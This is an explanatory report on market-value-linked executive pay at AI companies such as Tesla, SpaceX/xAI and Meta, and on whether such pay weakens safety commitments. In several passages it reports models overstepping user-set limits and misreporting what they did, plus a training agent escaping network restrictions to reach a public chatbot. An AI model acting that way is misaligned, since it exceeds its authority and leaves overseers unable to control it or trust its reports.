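# Executive pay tied to market-value targets and its effect on safety at AI companies

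## How pay tied to market value works, and what commitment to safety means

Some companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) pay their top executives partly in stock that becomes valuable only if the company's market value reaches a set level. Market value, or market capitalisation, is the share price multiplied by the number of shares outstanding. Tesla and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, both have such plans. These executives also decide how long to test an AI model and when to release it, so the awards may affect how safely the company behaves.

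Northmere, an invented AI company, plans to release a new model next month. In the last round of testing, its safety team finds that the model sometimes keeps working past the limits a user has set and then misreports what it did. The chief executive can release the model on schedule, or he can delay it for some months so engineers can work on the fault, which might let a rival launch first. Part of his pay depends on Northmere's market value. Does that pay change his decision, and if so, in which direction?

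Real companies face the same choice. In September 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, shelved the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported that the model had gone beyond its authorised tasks in internal tests and had not always accurately disclosed what it did. "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off," said Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model had become less likely to give up on hard tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

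### Shares, options and targets

Suppose Northmere has 1 billion shares outstanding and each trades at $100, so its market value is $100 billion. The chief executive already owns some of those shares, and their value rises and falls with the company's, whatever the board grants him next.

The simplest award the board can add is restricted stock, shares that it grants now but that he forfeits if he does not meet stated conditions. Often the only condition is that he stays for some years. Once he has met the conditions, the shares vest, meaning that he owns them outright. The standard wait for chief executives is three to four years, according to figures from the pay-data firm Equilar cited in *Swinging for the Fences* (Larcker, Seru and Tayan, 2026).

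A stock option is a right to buy a share at a fixed exercise price. If Northmere's chief executive holds options with an exercise price of $100 and the shares rise to $140, he can buy a $140 share for $100. If the shares fall to $60, he won't use the options.

The board can attach a market-value target to either instrument. Northmere might grant restricted shares that vest only if its market value reaches $180 billion, which equals a share price of $180 with 1 billion shares outstanding. Unless the plan adjusts for new shares, Northmere could move towards that target by issuing shares to buy another business, with no rise in its share price. The board can also require an operating milestone, a business result such as a level of revenue or profit, alongside the market-value target.

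The table shows what three awards are worth before tax when their term ends. It assumes the chief executive has stayed long enough to collect them and the number of shares outstanding has not changed.

| Northmere's market value | Share price | 1 million plain shares | 1 million options, exercise price $100 | 1 million shares released only at $180 billion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $20 billion | $20 | $20 million | $0 | $0 |
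| $60 billion | $60 | $60 million | $0 | $0 |
| $100 billion (today) | $100 | $100 million | $0 | $0 |
| $140 billion | $140 | $140 million | $40 million | $0 |
| $180 billion | $180 | $180 million | $80 million | $180 million |

If the company's value rises by $80 billion from today's level, the plain shares and the options each gain $80 million, and the shares with the target gain $180 million. If it falls by the same amount, the plain shares lose $80 million and the other two lose nothing. A pay schedule has a steep payoff, which economists call convexity, when it gains more from a large rise in value than it loses from an equal fall.

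The table simplifies in three ways. An option costs a company less to grant than a share, so a board with a fixed budget can grant more options than shares, which widens the contrast between them. Steepness also depends on the company's current market value. If Northmere had already reached $175 billion, a fall would cost the chief executive an award he had nearly earned. The table also leaves out his other holdings. If he owns 50 million Northmere shares, an $80 billion fall in the company's value costs him $4 billion, far more than the $180 million award.

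Boards often divide a large award into tranches, each with its own target. In 2020, according to Larcker and colleagues, Airbnb granted its chief executive ten tranches of 1.2 million shares, with share-price targets that rose from $125 to $485 in steps of $40. The top target required a market value of $291 billion, compared with a starting value of $75 billion.

Tranches replace one big jump in pay with several smaller ones. Suppose Northmere splits its million shares into four equal tranches with targets of $120 billion, $140 billion, $160 billion and $180 billion. At a market value of $139 billion, the chief executive has earned one tranche, worth just under $35 million. At $140 billion, he has earned two, worth $70 million. The same $1 billion rise would add only $1 million to the value of a million shares with no targets attached. Larcker and colleagues point out that incentives therefore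 spike near each threshold, and that executives may take short-term actions to reach it.

Performance conditions are common in executive pay. *Executive Compensation* (Edmans, Gabaix and Jenter, 2017) reviews research finding that the share of the 750 largest US public companies using stock awards with performance conditions rose from 20% in 1998 to 70% in 2012. Those conditions were more often tied to accounting results, such as earnings, than to the share price. Awards that pay out only if a company multiplies in value are much rarer. *More CEOs want Elon Musk–style 'moonshot' pay packages* (Gerut, 2025) reported a count of about 16 among large listed companies, with terms of five to ten years rather than the more usual three.

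Many of these awards are also mega grants, a term that refers only to size and means single equity awards worth $100 million or more when granted. Larcker and colleagues examined 40 mega grants made to 28 chief executives between 2016 and 2022, and more than a third had no performance condition.

### Why boards grant such awards

The standard justification for paying executives in stock is the agency problem. Shareholders own a company but managers run it, and shareholders cannot watch everything managers do or always know what they should be doing. A self-interested manager may then put in little effort, or expand the company for his own benefit rather than the owners'. Edmans and colleagues explain that stock pay brings their interests closer together by making the manager's wealth rise and fall with the shareholders'.

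That argument supports plain shares. The case for steep payoffs also depends on how executives treat risk. A shareholder with a hundred investments loses little if one fails, but an executive with most of his wealth in one company could lose most of it, so he may turn down risky projects that shareholders would want him to take. Options offset some of this caution because they limit what he loses. Edmans and colleagues report that plain stock does better than options in several calibrated models where the chief executive chooses only how hard to work. Options can be better when he also chooses how much risk the company takes, provided that the extra risk comes from projects worth doing.

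Boards also want to keep executives from leaving. The founder of Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, was growing restless after almost three decades. Hadi Partovi, who chairs the board's pay committee, told Gerut that the founder could have earned far more from a new start-up than from making Axon ten times as valuable under his old pay plan. The board gave him an award in 12 tranches, each requiring another $1 billion of market value, alongside revenue and profit goals. His salary was about $31,000. He met every target in five years, half the time allowed.

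Another reason for such pay is the wish for very large gains. Larcker and colleagues compare mega grants to venture capital, where a few huge gains have to cover many losses, and they think the structure may suit a market in which the winner takes nearly everything. Many AI executives and investors would probably describe their market this way. Larcker and colleagues warn that in steadier industries, such pay may encourage executives to widen the range of outcomes without improving the average.

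Axon's result was not typical. Among the awards in Larcker and colleagues' sample whose terms had ended, the median chief executive received 25% of the value the company first estimated, and several received nothing. Companies beat the S&P 500 during only 13 of the 40 awards. This does not prove that the awards failed, since boards may have used them at companies that were already unlikely to do well, and nobody can observe how the same companies would have done without them.

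Boards can also change a target after setting it. Once an executive sees that he will miss it, the award stops motivating him and the board comes under pressure to change the terms. According to Gerut, an award to the chief executive of Corpay, a payments company, originally required the share price to close at $350 or more for ten consecutive trading days. In 2024 the board cut that to three days, and the chief executive met the easier test.

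Some economists doubt that boards set pay in shareholders' interests. Edmans and colleagues describe a "rent extraction view", which holds that executives largely set their own pay with the help of compliant directors and take as much as they can without provoking investors. Larcker and colleagues say some mega grants may reflect a chief executive's power over the board.

Both accounts concern shareholders and managers, and neither covers outside harm, or damage to people other than the company and its shareholders. If a Northmere model helps a criminal break into a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients bear most of the loss. The chief executive's stock reflects that loss only to the extent that lawsuits, regulators or departing customers cost the company money. A board can tie pay to safety more directly by adding a safety condition to the award, a term that reduces, delays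 or cancels pay if the company does not meet a stated safety requirement. It can also adopt a clawback, a rule that lets the company take back pay it has already awarded.

### What counts as commitment to safety

Commitment to safety means a company's willingness to give up speed, revenue or capability to reduce the risk of harm, judged by what the company does. Words alone are weak evidence because nearly every AI company says it cares about safety, and saying so takes little effort. In 2023, researchers at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, used the related idea of costly signals, meaning statements or actions for which the sender loses something if it fails to follow through. Their examples include public promises to test models, which embarrass a company that breaks them, and investment in testing facilities, which the company pays for from the start.

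Spending is the clearest of the observable decisions. Chips and researchers that Northmere assigns to safety testing are not available to train its next model. But a company can also count work as safety spending without giving anything up. For example, making a model follow instructions more reliably reduces some dangers and also makes the product easier to sell.

Delays are easier to see from outside. OpenAI gave up an October launch when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which is evidence of commitment to safety. But the model overstepped its users' instructions, which also made it a poor product, so OpenAI might have held it back for commercial reasons alone. A pause a few days earlier is harder to explain as quality control. On 20 September, an AI agent in training got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint reported that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating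 its most powerful models, and stopped running them with access to tools, until it had further precautions in place.

A company can also release a model to only a few users, or publish its test results. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, did both in April 2026. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that Anthropic judged the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview too advanced for a broad release. The company gave selected technology partners access so that defenders could prepare, and published a 244-page system card, which describes a model's abilities and safety test results. A company that restricts access gives up sales to everyone else, but it may also gain favourable publicity, so its net sacrifice is hard to measure.

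The remaining test is whether a company keeps its published promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments the companies had made to the US government from 2023 on. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence of each. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Companies averaged 17% on protecting model weights (the numerical values that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), and 11 scored zero.

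A zero in that study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that the company kept its promise. The company may still have kept it, and may have good reason not to disclose how it guards its model weights. The scores therefore reflect both what companies do and how much they disclose. They also cannot show whether the promise changed a company's behaviour.

Accident counts are an imperfect measure of a company's commitment to safety because serious accidents are rare and depend partly on luck. A reckless company can go years without one. Counts also depend on how hard a company looks for accidents and how much it discloses. The public knows about the agent that reached the chatbot because OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and OpenAI later reported the episode. A company without such monitoring might have had nothing to report.

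There are three broad views of how pay tied to market value affects a company's commitment to safety. The first is that market-value targets weaken it. The second is that stock awards protect it if executives must hold them for many years. The third is that pay matters less than who controls the company and how much pressure it faces from competitors.

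## The pay plans at Tesla, SpaceX and Meta, and pay at their rivals

Today's largest awards are modeled on the one Tesla gave its chief executive, Elon Musk, in 2018. It consisted of stock options in 12 tranches, the first requiring a market value of $100 billion and each later one another $50 billion, up to $650 billion. Musk also had to meet revenue or profit milestones. Tesla was worth less than $60 billion when it granted the award, and by 2023 it had met the conditions for every tranche. A shareholder lawsuit over the award lasted for years. Tesla, SpaceX and Meta have since granted awards that pay out in full only if the company is worth several trillion dollars.

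### Tesla's 2025 award

Tesla granted Musk 423,743,904 restricted shares on 3 September 2025. Tesla's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to the US securities regulator, includes the full agreement. The award has 12 equal tranches of about 35.3 million shares. Their market-value targets rise from $2 trillion to $6.5 trillion in steps of $500 billion, and the last two are $7.5 trillion and $8.5 trillion. Tesla was worth a little over $1 trillion on the grant date. Musk has until 3 September 2035 to meet the targets.

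The first tranche also requires any one of 12 operating milestones, the second requires any two, and so on up to the last, which requires all 12. Four of the milestones concern products:

- 20 million cars delivered since Tesla began
- 10 million active subscriptions to its driving software, known as FSD
- 1 million robots delivered since the grant date
- 1 million robotaxis in commercial operation

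The other eight are levels of profit over four consecutive quarters. The levels are $50 billion, $80 billion, $130 billion, $210 billion, $300 billion and $400 billion, and Tesla must earn $400 billion in three separate periods. Tesla measures profit as adjusted EBITDA, which is earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation, and also leaves out stock pay, write-downs, and gains or losses on digital assets.

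Because Musk can meet the milestones in any order, he doesn't need new AI products for most of the award. Profit milestones alone could cover the first eight tranches, up to a market value of $5.5 trillion, and car deliveries could cover the ninth. Only the last three tranches require milestones for robots, robotaxis and driving software.

None of the product goals depends on safety. A robotaxi counts if it uses Tesla's driving software to offer transport with no human driver in the vehicle, and the fleet must average 1 million vehicles over three months. The agreement sets no maximum crash rate. A robot counts once control of it passes to someone outside Tesla. Accidents can still reduce the award. The profit measure does not exclude the cost of recalls or legal damages, so an expensive accident would make the profit milestones harder to reach, and investors might also sell their shares.

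To meet a market-value target, Tesla must average at least that value over both the previous six months and the previous 30 days, so a brief jump in the share price isn't enough. Once Tesla has met a target, a later fall in its value doesn't undo that. If a safety scandal later halved the company's value, Musk would still have earned the tranche, although each share in it would be worth less.

Reaching a target by buying other businesses is harder under Tesla's plan than under Northmere's. If Tesla pays more than $20 billion for a company, every unmet target rises by the purchase price, but smaller acquisitions don't change the targets.

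Shares that Musk earns in the first five years vest, or become his outright, in March 2033, seven and a half years after the grant. Those he earns later vest in September 2035. Until the shares vest, he must remain chief executive or hold a senior post running product development or operations. For the last two tranches, he must also produce a succession plan that the directors approve. He generally cannot sell shares until five years after earning them, except to pay taxes. If he earned a tranche in September 2034, he would have to hold most of it until September 2039.

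At vesting, Tesla deducts $334.09 per share, the share price on the grant date. Musk can pay the deduction in cash or give up shares of the same value. A tranche that vests when the shares trade at $1,000 is worth $35.3 billion before the deduction and about $23.5 billion after it. If the shares trade at $334.09 or less, he gets nothing. The award is legally restricted stock, but it pays like a stock option with an exercise price of $334.09 and a market-value target.

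Musk's existing stake is much larger than any single tranche. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a June 2026 draft of its listing document, gives his holding in Tesla as about 20% in November 2025. If Tesla's shares traded at $550 when the company reached $2 trillion, the first tranche would be worth about $7.6 billion after the deduction. A 20% stake would be worth $400 billion, so a 2% fall in the share price would cost him roughly what he had gained from the tranche. The full award, however, would be worth about $706 billion at $2,000 a share.

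### When a regulator blocks a Tesla product

The Tesla agreement includes a clause for "Covered Events", which are events outside the company's control that hinder its new products. The clause applies to the goals for driving software, robots and robotaxis, but not to the goal for car deliveries. Wars, pandemics and natural disasters count. So do laws, regulations and other "governmental action or inaction", including enforcement policies, that restrict how these products are designed, sold or operated. A regulator's delay in approving robotaxis would therefore qualify if it substantially reduced Tesla's ability to meet the goal.

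After a Covered Event, Musk can earn a tranche without meeting the usual number of operating milestones, but not before September 2028, three years after the grant. Tesla's market value must average at least the target over a year, as well as over the usual six-month and 30-day periods.

It is unclear how much the clause excuses. Its heading refers to the "Deemed Achievement of New Product Goals", which suggests that it covers at most the three product goals. On that reading, if governments blocked all three products, Musk could still earn the whole award without any robotaxis, provided Tesla met every profit goal, the car goal and the market-value targets. But the clause's main sentence lets a tranche qualify "despite not meeting the required number of Operational Milestones", and those include the profit goals, so a broad reading might excuse them too.

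The clause also doesn't settle what happens when Tesla's own conduct leads to a restriction. If its robotaxis injured several people and a state suspended them, Musk could argue that the suspension was a government action outside Tesla's control. Directors could answer that Tesla caused it by running unsafe cars. The agreement gives the final decision to directors with no personal interest in the award, who must act in good faith.

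This could improve or harm safety. Without the clause, Musk could lose part of his award whenever a regulator held back a product for good reason, so he would have more to gain from fighting the regulator. With it, he may lose less if an unsafe product provokes a ban, though a ban would probably still lower Tesla's share price, and the market-value target still applies.

### Clawback, dismissal and the shareholder vote

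Tesla's award has no safety condition. It is subject to any clawback policy the company adopts, provided the policy doesn't discriminate against Musk beyond what the law requires. Tesla could adopt a policy that covers safety failures, but the agreement doesn't require it to.

Musk would also lose his unvested shares if the board dismissed him for cause. The grounds are a conviction for a felony or another serious charge, persistent refusal to follow the board's reasonable directions, and wilful gross neglect or misconduct that materially harms Tesla. He has a defence to that last ground if he reasonably believed he was acting in Tesla's interests, and an injury to someone outside Tesla counts under it only if it also harms the company. If the board dismissed him without cause, every share he had already earned would vest at once.

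If another company bought Tesla, the operating milestones would no longer apply. Whether a market-value target was met would depend on the higher of the purchase price and the latest share price, and any tranche whose target was unmet would lapse.

Shareholders approved the award on 6 November 2025, with about 1.89 billion votes for and 565 million against, or 77% support excluding abstentions. At the same meeting, they rejected a proposal for Tesla to study and report on adding sustainability measures to executive pay, with about 9% in favor. Sustainability is a different subject from AI safety, but the result suggests that Tesla's shareholders had little interest in pay conditions beyond financial and product goals.

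### SpaceX's two awards

SpaceX bought xAI, which develops the Grok models, on 2 February 2026. Musk is chief executive of both SpaceX and Tesla. SpaceX reported that it pays him a salary of $54,080 and gave him no stock award in 2025. Its board gave him two stock awards in 2026.

The January award consists of 1 billion restricted shares in 15 equal tranches. The market-value targets run from $500 billion to $7.5 trillion in steps of $500 billion. Every tranche also requires SpaceX to establish a permanent human colony on Mars with at least 1 million inhabitants. Under the terms SpaceX filed, each tranche has its own target, although Fortune (2026) reported that the shares vest only if SpaceX reaches $7.5 trillion. If the colony existed and SpaceX were worth $3 trillion, Musk would earn six of the 15 tranches.

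The March award consists of 302,072,285 restricted shares in 12 tranches, with targets from $1.065 trillion to $6.565 trillion. It requires data centres outside Earth "capable of delivering 100 terawatts of compute per year". The agreement does not define that phrase further, and "per year" is odd because a terawatt is already a rate of energy use. The world uses electricity at an average rate of roughly 3.5 terawatts.

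Earlier reports gave smaller share counts. Dawn's *SpaceX ties Elon Musk's compensation to Mars colonisation goal*, which carried a Reuters investigation, put the two awards at 200 million and 60.4 million shares. SpaceX shareholders then approved a five-for-one share split, as Malay Mail (2026) reported in May. The split increased the number of shares in the awards but did not change their value.

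In the original *Class B Restricted Stock Award Agreement* (2026), the 15 targets for SpaceX's Mars award ran from $400 billion to $6 trillion. SpaceX raised them after it bought xAI, because the purchase made the company more valuable without any growth in its existing business. The board can adjust the targets again after major acquisitions, sales or other corporate actions, and it decides the size of the change. Tesla uses a formula to adjust its targets for acquisitions.

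SpaceX also uses a weaker test of market value. It multiplies the shares outstanding by the closing price on a single trading day, so one unusually good day could be enough to reach a target. The board can certify the market-value target and the Mars colony on different dates. Musk might therefore be able to secure a target during a brief surge and collect the shares years later, though the wording is unclear on whether he could still do so if the company's value had fallen by then.

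SpaceX sold shares to the public at $135 each, according to its *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026), and Fortune put the company's expected value at $1.75 trillion. At that value, SpaceX had passed the first three market-value targets in Musk's Mars award and the first two in his computing award. But he had not earned any of the shares, because the awards also have Mars and computing requirements that had not been met.

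The Mars award may add little to Musk's present incentives, by a rough calculation. At $135 a share, a value of $1.75 trillion implies about 13 billion shares. If SpaceX rises from $1.9 trillion to $2 trillion, Musk's existing stake of about 5 billion shares gains roughly $38 billion. Reaching the $2 trillion target also gives him a claim to another 66.7 million shares, worth about $10 billion at that price. If the colony has a 1% chance of existing while he still works at SpaceX, the expected value of that claim is only about $100 million. The 1% is an assumption for illustration, and Musk's decisions would depend on his own estimate, which may be far higher.

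Musk can already vote all 1.3 billion unvested shares in the awards, so they add to his control of SpaceX even if he never earns them. The awards don't expire as long as he works at the company.

#### The earlier award at xAI

The computing award replaced one that xAI gave Musk on 26 November 2025, which depended more purely on market value. After adjustment for the merger, the older award entitled him to shares equal to 0.20% of the company each time its valuation reached one of 12 targets, from $1.065 trillion to $6.565 trillion. As SpaceX describes it, he had to stay with the company but did not have to meet an operating milestone.

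Musk had already reached the first valuation target before the merger and received 25,172,695 shares for it. In March 2026 SpaceX cancelled the whole award, including those shares, which would have been worth about $3.4 billion at the June listing price. Musk accepted the new award in its place under a second *Class B Restricted Stock Award Agreement* (2026). For about four months before that, the head of an AI developer had an award under which a higher valuation was enough to earn more stock. The new award also requires an enormous amount of computing in space, which makes the payoff much more distant.

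#### Safety terms and other SpaceX executives

Neither SpaceX award has a safety condition. Both are subject to any clawback policy the company adopts, and SpaceX said it would introduce one that meets the Nasdaq stock exchange's rules. Those rules require companies to recover certain executive pay when they correct faulty accounts. An unsafe AI model would not trigger them unless it led to such a correction.

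Other SpaceX executives have more conventional pay. Gwynne Shotwell, the president, received $85.8 million in 2025, nearly all of it in stock options. The largest grant gave her 3,537,740 options with an exercise price of $42.40. These vest between 2027 and 2031 if she stays, with no market-value target. At the listing price of $135, they would be worth about $328 million if she could exercise them all.

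Bret Johnsen, SpaceX's chief financial officer, holds some options that vest when the company meets technical goals. Part of one grant vests as SpaceX cuts the cost of sending a ton to orbit by 50%, 80% and 90%, and the rest depends on cutting the cost of its Starlink internet service. SpaceX can therefore tie executive pay to engineering results. But these goals reward lower costs, and a safety goal would need a measure that outsiders trust.

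Corporate governance experts told Reuters, in the report Dawn carried, that SpaceX's awards to Musk could cause tension with Tesla's shareholders. Tesla is paying him to build robots and driving software, and SpaceX to put data centres in orbit. He gains at both companies if their AI businesses grow, but he has to divide his time between them.

### Meta's stock options

In March 2026 Meta, which develops AI models, offered top executives stock options for the first time since its stock-market listing in 2012, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Offers Top Execs Stock Options for First Time Since IPO* (2026). The recipients include Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, and Chris Cox, the chief product officer, as well as Meta's president and its heads of finance, operations and legal affairs. Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive, received no options.

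Dey and Paul (2026) reported in *Meta boosts top executives' pay with stock options* that Meta wanted to keep its senior staff while AI companies were competing hard for talent. A Meta spokesperson told Bloomberg that the stock options were for leaders directly responsible for the company's most important strategic bets.

The options come in seven tranches, with exercise prices from $1,116.08 to $3,727.12. Meta's shares were trading at $671.34 when Fortune (2026) reported on the plan in April, so they would have to rise 66% before any of the options were worth exercising. The highest exercise price corresponds to a market value of $9.46 trillion, compared with about $1.7 trillion at the April share price.

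The top tranche of Meta's options can vest even if the company never reaches a market value of $9.46 trillion, because the share price affects only how soon the options vest. Until 14 February 2028, each tranche vests in full as soon as the share price reaches that tranche's exercise price. If the share price has not reached it by then, the tranche vests in stages as long as the executive stays. An executive could therefore hold fully vested options that are not worth exercising because the shares still trade below the exercise price.

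If Meta's shares reach $2,000, an executive can use an option from the first tranche to buy a share for $1,116.08, a gain of $883.92. An option from the top tranche has an exercise price of $3,727.12, so using it then would lose money. If the shares reach $3,727.12, the gain on a first-tranche option is $2,611.04. A top-tranche option produces a gain only if the share price rises above that level.

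Meta's plan therefore lacks the sudden jumps in the Tesla and SpaceX awards. When Tesla reaches a market-value target and the required milestones, Musk earns a whole tranche worth billions of dollars at once. Meta's executives instead gain one dollar per option for each dollar the share price rises above the exercise price. Larcker and colleagues' warning about short-term actions near a threshold applies less strongly to Meta's plan, although reaching an exercise price before February 2028 does speed up vesting.

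The options still pay out steeply as the share price rises, but if Meta's shares fall from $671 to $300, executives lose only the chance of a later gain on them. Meta offsets this somewhat with restricted stock units, which are promises of shares that vest every quarter over four years and lose value when the share price falls. Under the published terms, vesting of the options depends on the share price and continued service, with no safety condition.

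### How the plans treat a delay

The table compares the four awards.

| Award | Instrument | Market value needed | Other requirement | How the company tests market value | Deadline | Safety condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, September 2025 | 423.7 million restricted shares | $2 trillion to $8.5 trillion | 1 to 12 operating milestones | Six-month and 30-day averages | September 2035 | None |
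| SpaceX, January 2026 | 1 billion restricted shares | $500 billion to $7.5 trillion | Mars colony of 1 million people | One day's closing price | None | None |
| SpaceX, March 2026 | 302.1 million restricted shares | $1.065 trillion to $6.565 trillion | Data centres in space | One day's closing price | None | None |
| Meta, March 2026 | Stock options | About $2.8 trillion to $9.46 trillion before the options pay | None | Share price affects only the speed of vesting | February 2028 for early vesting | None in the vesting terms |

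Suppose each company holds back an AI product for six months to fix a safety fault. We can estimate from the pay plans' terms how the delay would affect each award, but nobody has measured how executives respond to that effect.

At Tesla, suspending robotaxis would interrupt the three-month average that Musk needs for one milestone. In 2027 that would probably matter little, because he could meet other milestones first and would have eight years left. In early 2035 the same suspension could cost him the last tranche, worth tens of billions of dollars. If a regulator ordered the suspension, Musk might be able to rely on the Covered Event clause. If Tesla's engineers recommended it and he agreed, the clause would probably not help him, because the cause would be within the company's control. This gives him some reason to wait for a regulator to act.

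Musk's SpaceX awards have no deadlines, so he could not miss one by delaying a Grok model. He would lose money mainly through his existing stake, if investors thought the delay had weakened xAI. Fortune (2026) valued that stake at about $825 billion in June, so a 1% fall would cost him more than $8 billion. It would also lose value if he released an unsafe model that alarmed investors.

Meta's executives have a closer date to consider, February 2028. If a delay kept the shares below an exercise price until after then, the options at that price would vest more slowly. But an option that has only just reached its exercise price yields no profit if exercised immediately, so the executives would mostly just have to wait longer before they could leave with the options. A lower share price over several years would hurt them much more.

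### Pay at rival companies

Information about pay at rival AI companies is less complete. The figures below are general public knowledge from 2022 to early 2026. Newer grants may have replaced some of them, so the companies' latest filings are worth checking.

| Company and leader | Annual pay | Ownership | What stock pay depends on | Safety condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Sam Altman | About $76,000 (2023) | No direct stake (late 2025) | No stock award known | None known |
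| Anthropic, Dario Amodei | Not published | Founder's stake, exact size not published | Not published | None known |
| Alphabet, Sundar Pichai | $226 million (2022), mostly a three-year stock grant | Under 1% | Staying, and for part of it returns compared with other large US companies | None known |
| Microsoft, Satya Nadella | $96.5 million (year to June 2025) | Under 1% | Staying, and for part of it business results and relative returns | Cybersecurity performance affects part of executive pay |
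| Nvidia, Jensen Huang | $49.9 million (year to January 2025) | About 3.5% | Operating profit and returns compared with other large US companies | None known |

None of the arrangements in the table includes a target for total market value. Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia tie some stock pay to how their returns compare with other companies'. If every large company's shares rise by 30%, an executive gets no extra credit under a relative measure, but the rise would bring Musk closer to his targets at Tesla. A relative measure can still reward an executive for beating rivals to a release.

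These leaders differ more in what they own than in their annual pay. Altman told a US Senate committee in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, and the company's restructuring in October 2025 did not give him any. Huang's stake in Nvidia was worth well over $100 billion by 2026, so a 1% move in the share price changes his wealth by much more than his annual pay. Amodei and Anthropic's other founders own shares in the company, whose value has risen very quickly, but they have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. If they keep that pledge, a higher valuation adds less to what they can spend on themselves, though it also gives them more to give to causes they care about.

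## The case that market-value targets weaken safety

An executive with a market-value target gains a great deal if the company's value passes the target, and the award costs him nothing if the value collapses. If less testing gives the company a better chance of passing the target, the award gives him a reason to test less.

The argument needs four premises:

- The award is large enough to outweigh what the executive could lose on shares he already owns.
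- He can change how much care the company takes.
- Taking less care sometimes improves the chance of a very high market value, for instance because the company launches before a rival.
- Other people bear most of the cost if things go wrong.

Those other people may be the company's shareholders or people with no connection to the company. A pay plan that protects shareholders can leave the public at just as much risk, so the two cases need to be calculated separately.

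### Executives against shareholders

Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion and its chief executive is choosing between two plans. Under the careful plan, the company finishes its safety work before releasing a new product and is certain to end up worth $1.5 trillion. Under the risky plan, it releases the product now, with a 30% chance of capturing the market and reaching $2.5 trillion, and a 70% chance that a serious fault emerges and its value falls to $0.4 trillion.

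The risky plan is worth 0.3 × $2.5 trillion + 0.7 × $0.4 trillion, or $1.03 trillion on average. That leaves shareholders $470 billion worse off on average than under the careful plan. The table shows the chief executive's expected payout from three kinds of pay, each covering 1% of the company's shares.

| | Careful plan | Risky plan, on average |
|---|---:|---:|
| Plain shares | $15 billion | $10.3 billion |
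| Options at today's share price | $5 billion | $4.5 billion |
| Shares released only at $2 trillion | $0 | $7.5 billion |

Plain shares favour the careful plan, and ordinary options narrowly favour it too. The award with the target favours the risky plan, because it pays the executive nothing whether the company is worth $1.5 trillion or collapses. A dislike of risk would normally restrain him, but the careful plan gives him no award to protect.

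Larcker and colleagues compare such awards to options whose exercise price is far above the current share price. Moderate improvements in the business add little to the awards' value, while extreme improvements add a lot. An executive who expects to get nothing from ordinary results can therefore rationally turn to what they call "risk-seeking in the domain of losses".

His existing stake, however, gives him a reason to prefer the careful plan. If he already owns a fraction *s* of the company, the careful plan gives him 1,500*s* billion dollars, and the risky plan gives him an average of 1,030*s* + 7.5 billion. The two are equal when 470*s* = 7.5, which makes *s* about 0.016, or 1.6%. The risky plan pays him more only if he owns less than that.

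Musk's stake in Tesla is far above this level. At $2.5 trillion, Tesla would have passed the first two targets in his 2025 award, each worth about 1% of the company. That would double the break-even stake to about 3.2%, but he owns around 20%, so he would do much better under the careful plan.

Meta's executives are closer to the example. They own far smaller fractions of their company, and their options are worth nothing unless the share price rises by about two-thirds. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Meta’s New Executive Pay Plan Ties Nearly $1 Billion to Stock Performance* (2026), the options expire if it doesn't do so within five years. Three of the executives each received 79,324 restricted stock units and 653,865 options. The stock units give them something to lose, but much less than a founder has.

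A board can weaken the incentive to choose the risky plan by adding a lower target. If it released half the award at $1.4 trillion and half at $2 trillion, each plan would pay $7.5 billion on average, and even a tiny existing stake would lead the executive to prefer the careful one. Tesla's lowest target was nearly double the company's value when the board granted the award, so Musk would earn nothing from it if Tesla had a good but unspectacular decade.

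The break-even stake also depends on how bad the gamble is for shareholders. In the example, they lose $470 billion on average, so a small stake is enough to stop it. If the careful plan instead led to a company worth $1.1 trillion, the risky plan would cost shareholders only $70 billion, and the executive would need a stake of nearly 11% to prefer the careful plan. An existing stake therefore deters gambles that are terrible for shareholders but does little to deter those that are only slightly bad for them.

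All of this shows only which plan pays the executive more. Economists have studied whether executives act on such incentives, mainly through stock options in other industries.

### Shareholders against the public

Many decisions about AI safety may not cost shareholders anything on average, in which case no amount of ordinary stock will make an executive more careful. For example, a company worth $1 trillion might consider a project with a 98% chance of adding $200 billion to its value. The project also has a 2% chance of causing a disaster that destroys the company and does $20 trillion of damage in total, about a sixth of what the world produces in a year.

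Shareholders expect to gain 0.98 × $200 billion − 0.02 × $1 trillion, which is $176 billion. Society as a whole expects 0.98 × $200 billion − 0.02 × $20 trillion, which is a loss of $204 billion. The results differ because shareholders can lose only $1 trillion, and the other $19 trillion of harm falls on other people.

Shareholders come out ahead on average as long as the chance of disaster is below about 17%, while society comes out ahead only if it is below about 1%.

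An executive who holds 1% of the company in plain shares expects to gain $1.76 billion from this project. He goes ahead because his interests match the shareholders' perfectly. An executive on a fixed salary would not have that reason. The problem here comes from stock pay in general and would arise even without a market-value target.

A target can make matters worse, however, by leading an executive to accept risks that even shareholders would refuse. If the chance of disaster rose to 20%, shareholders would expect to lose $40 billion and would want him to drop the project. But an award of 1% of the shares, released at $1.2 trillion, would pay him $12 billion if the project succeeded, or $9.6 billion on average. He would go ahead unless he already owned more than 24% of the company. If he did go ahead, society's expected loss would be $3.84 trillion.

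Limited liability lets shareholders ignore most of the damage from an accident. A shareholder can lose the money he put into the company's shares, but accident victims normally cannot pursue his house or savings. They can claim only against the company, and once its assets run out, the remaining victims get nothing.

The legal scholar Steven Shavell analysed the consequences in 1986 as the judgment-proof problem. A party is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages a court would award against it. Shavell showed that such a party takes too little care and engages in too much dangerous activity, because once the damages exceed its assets, further harm costs it nothing more.

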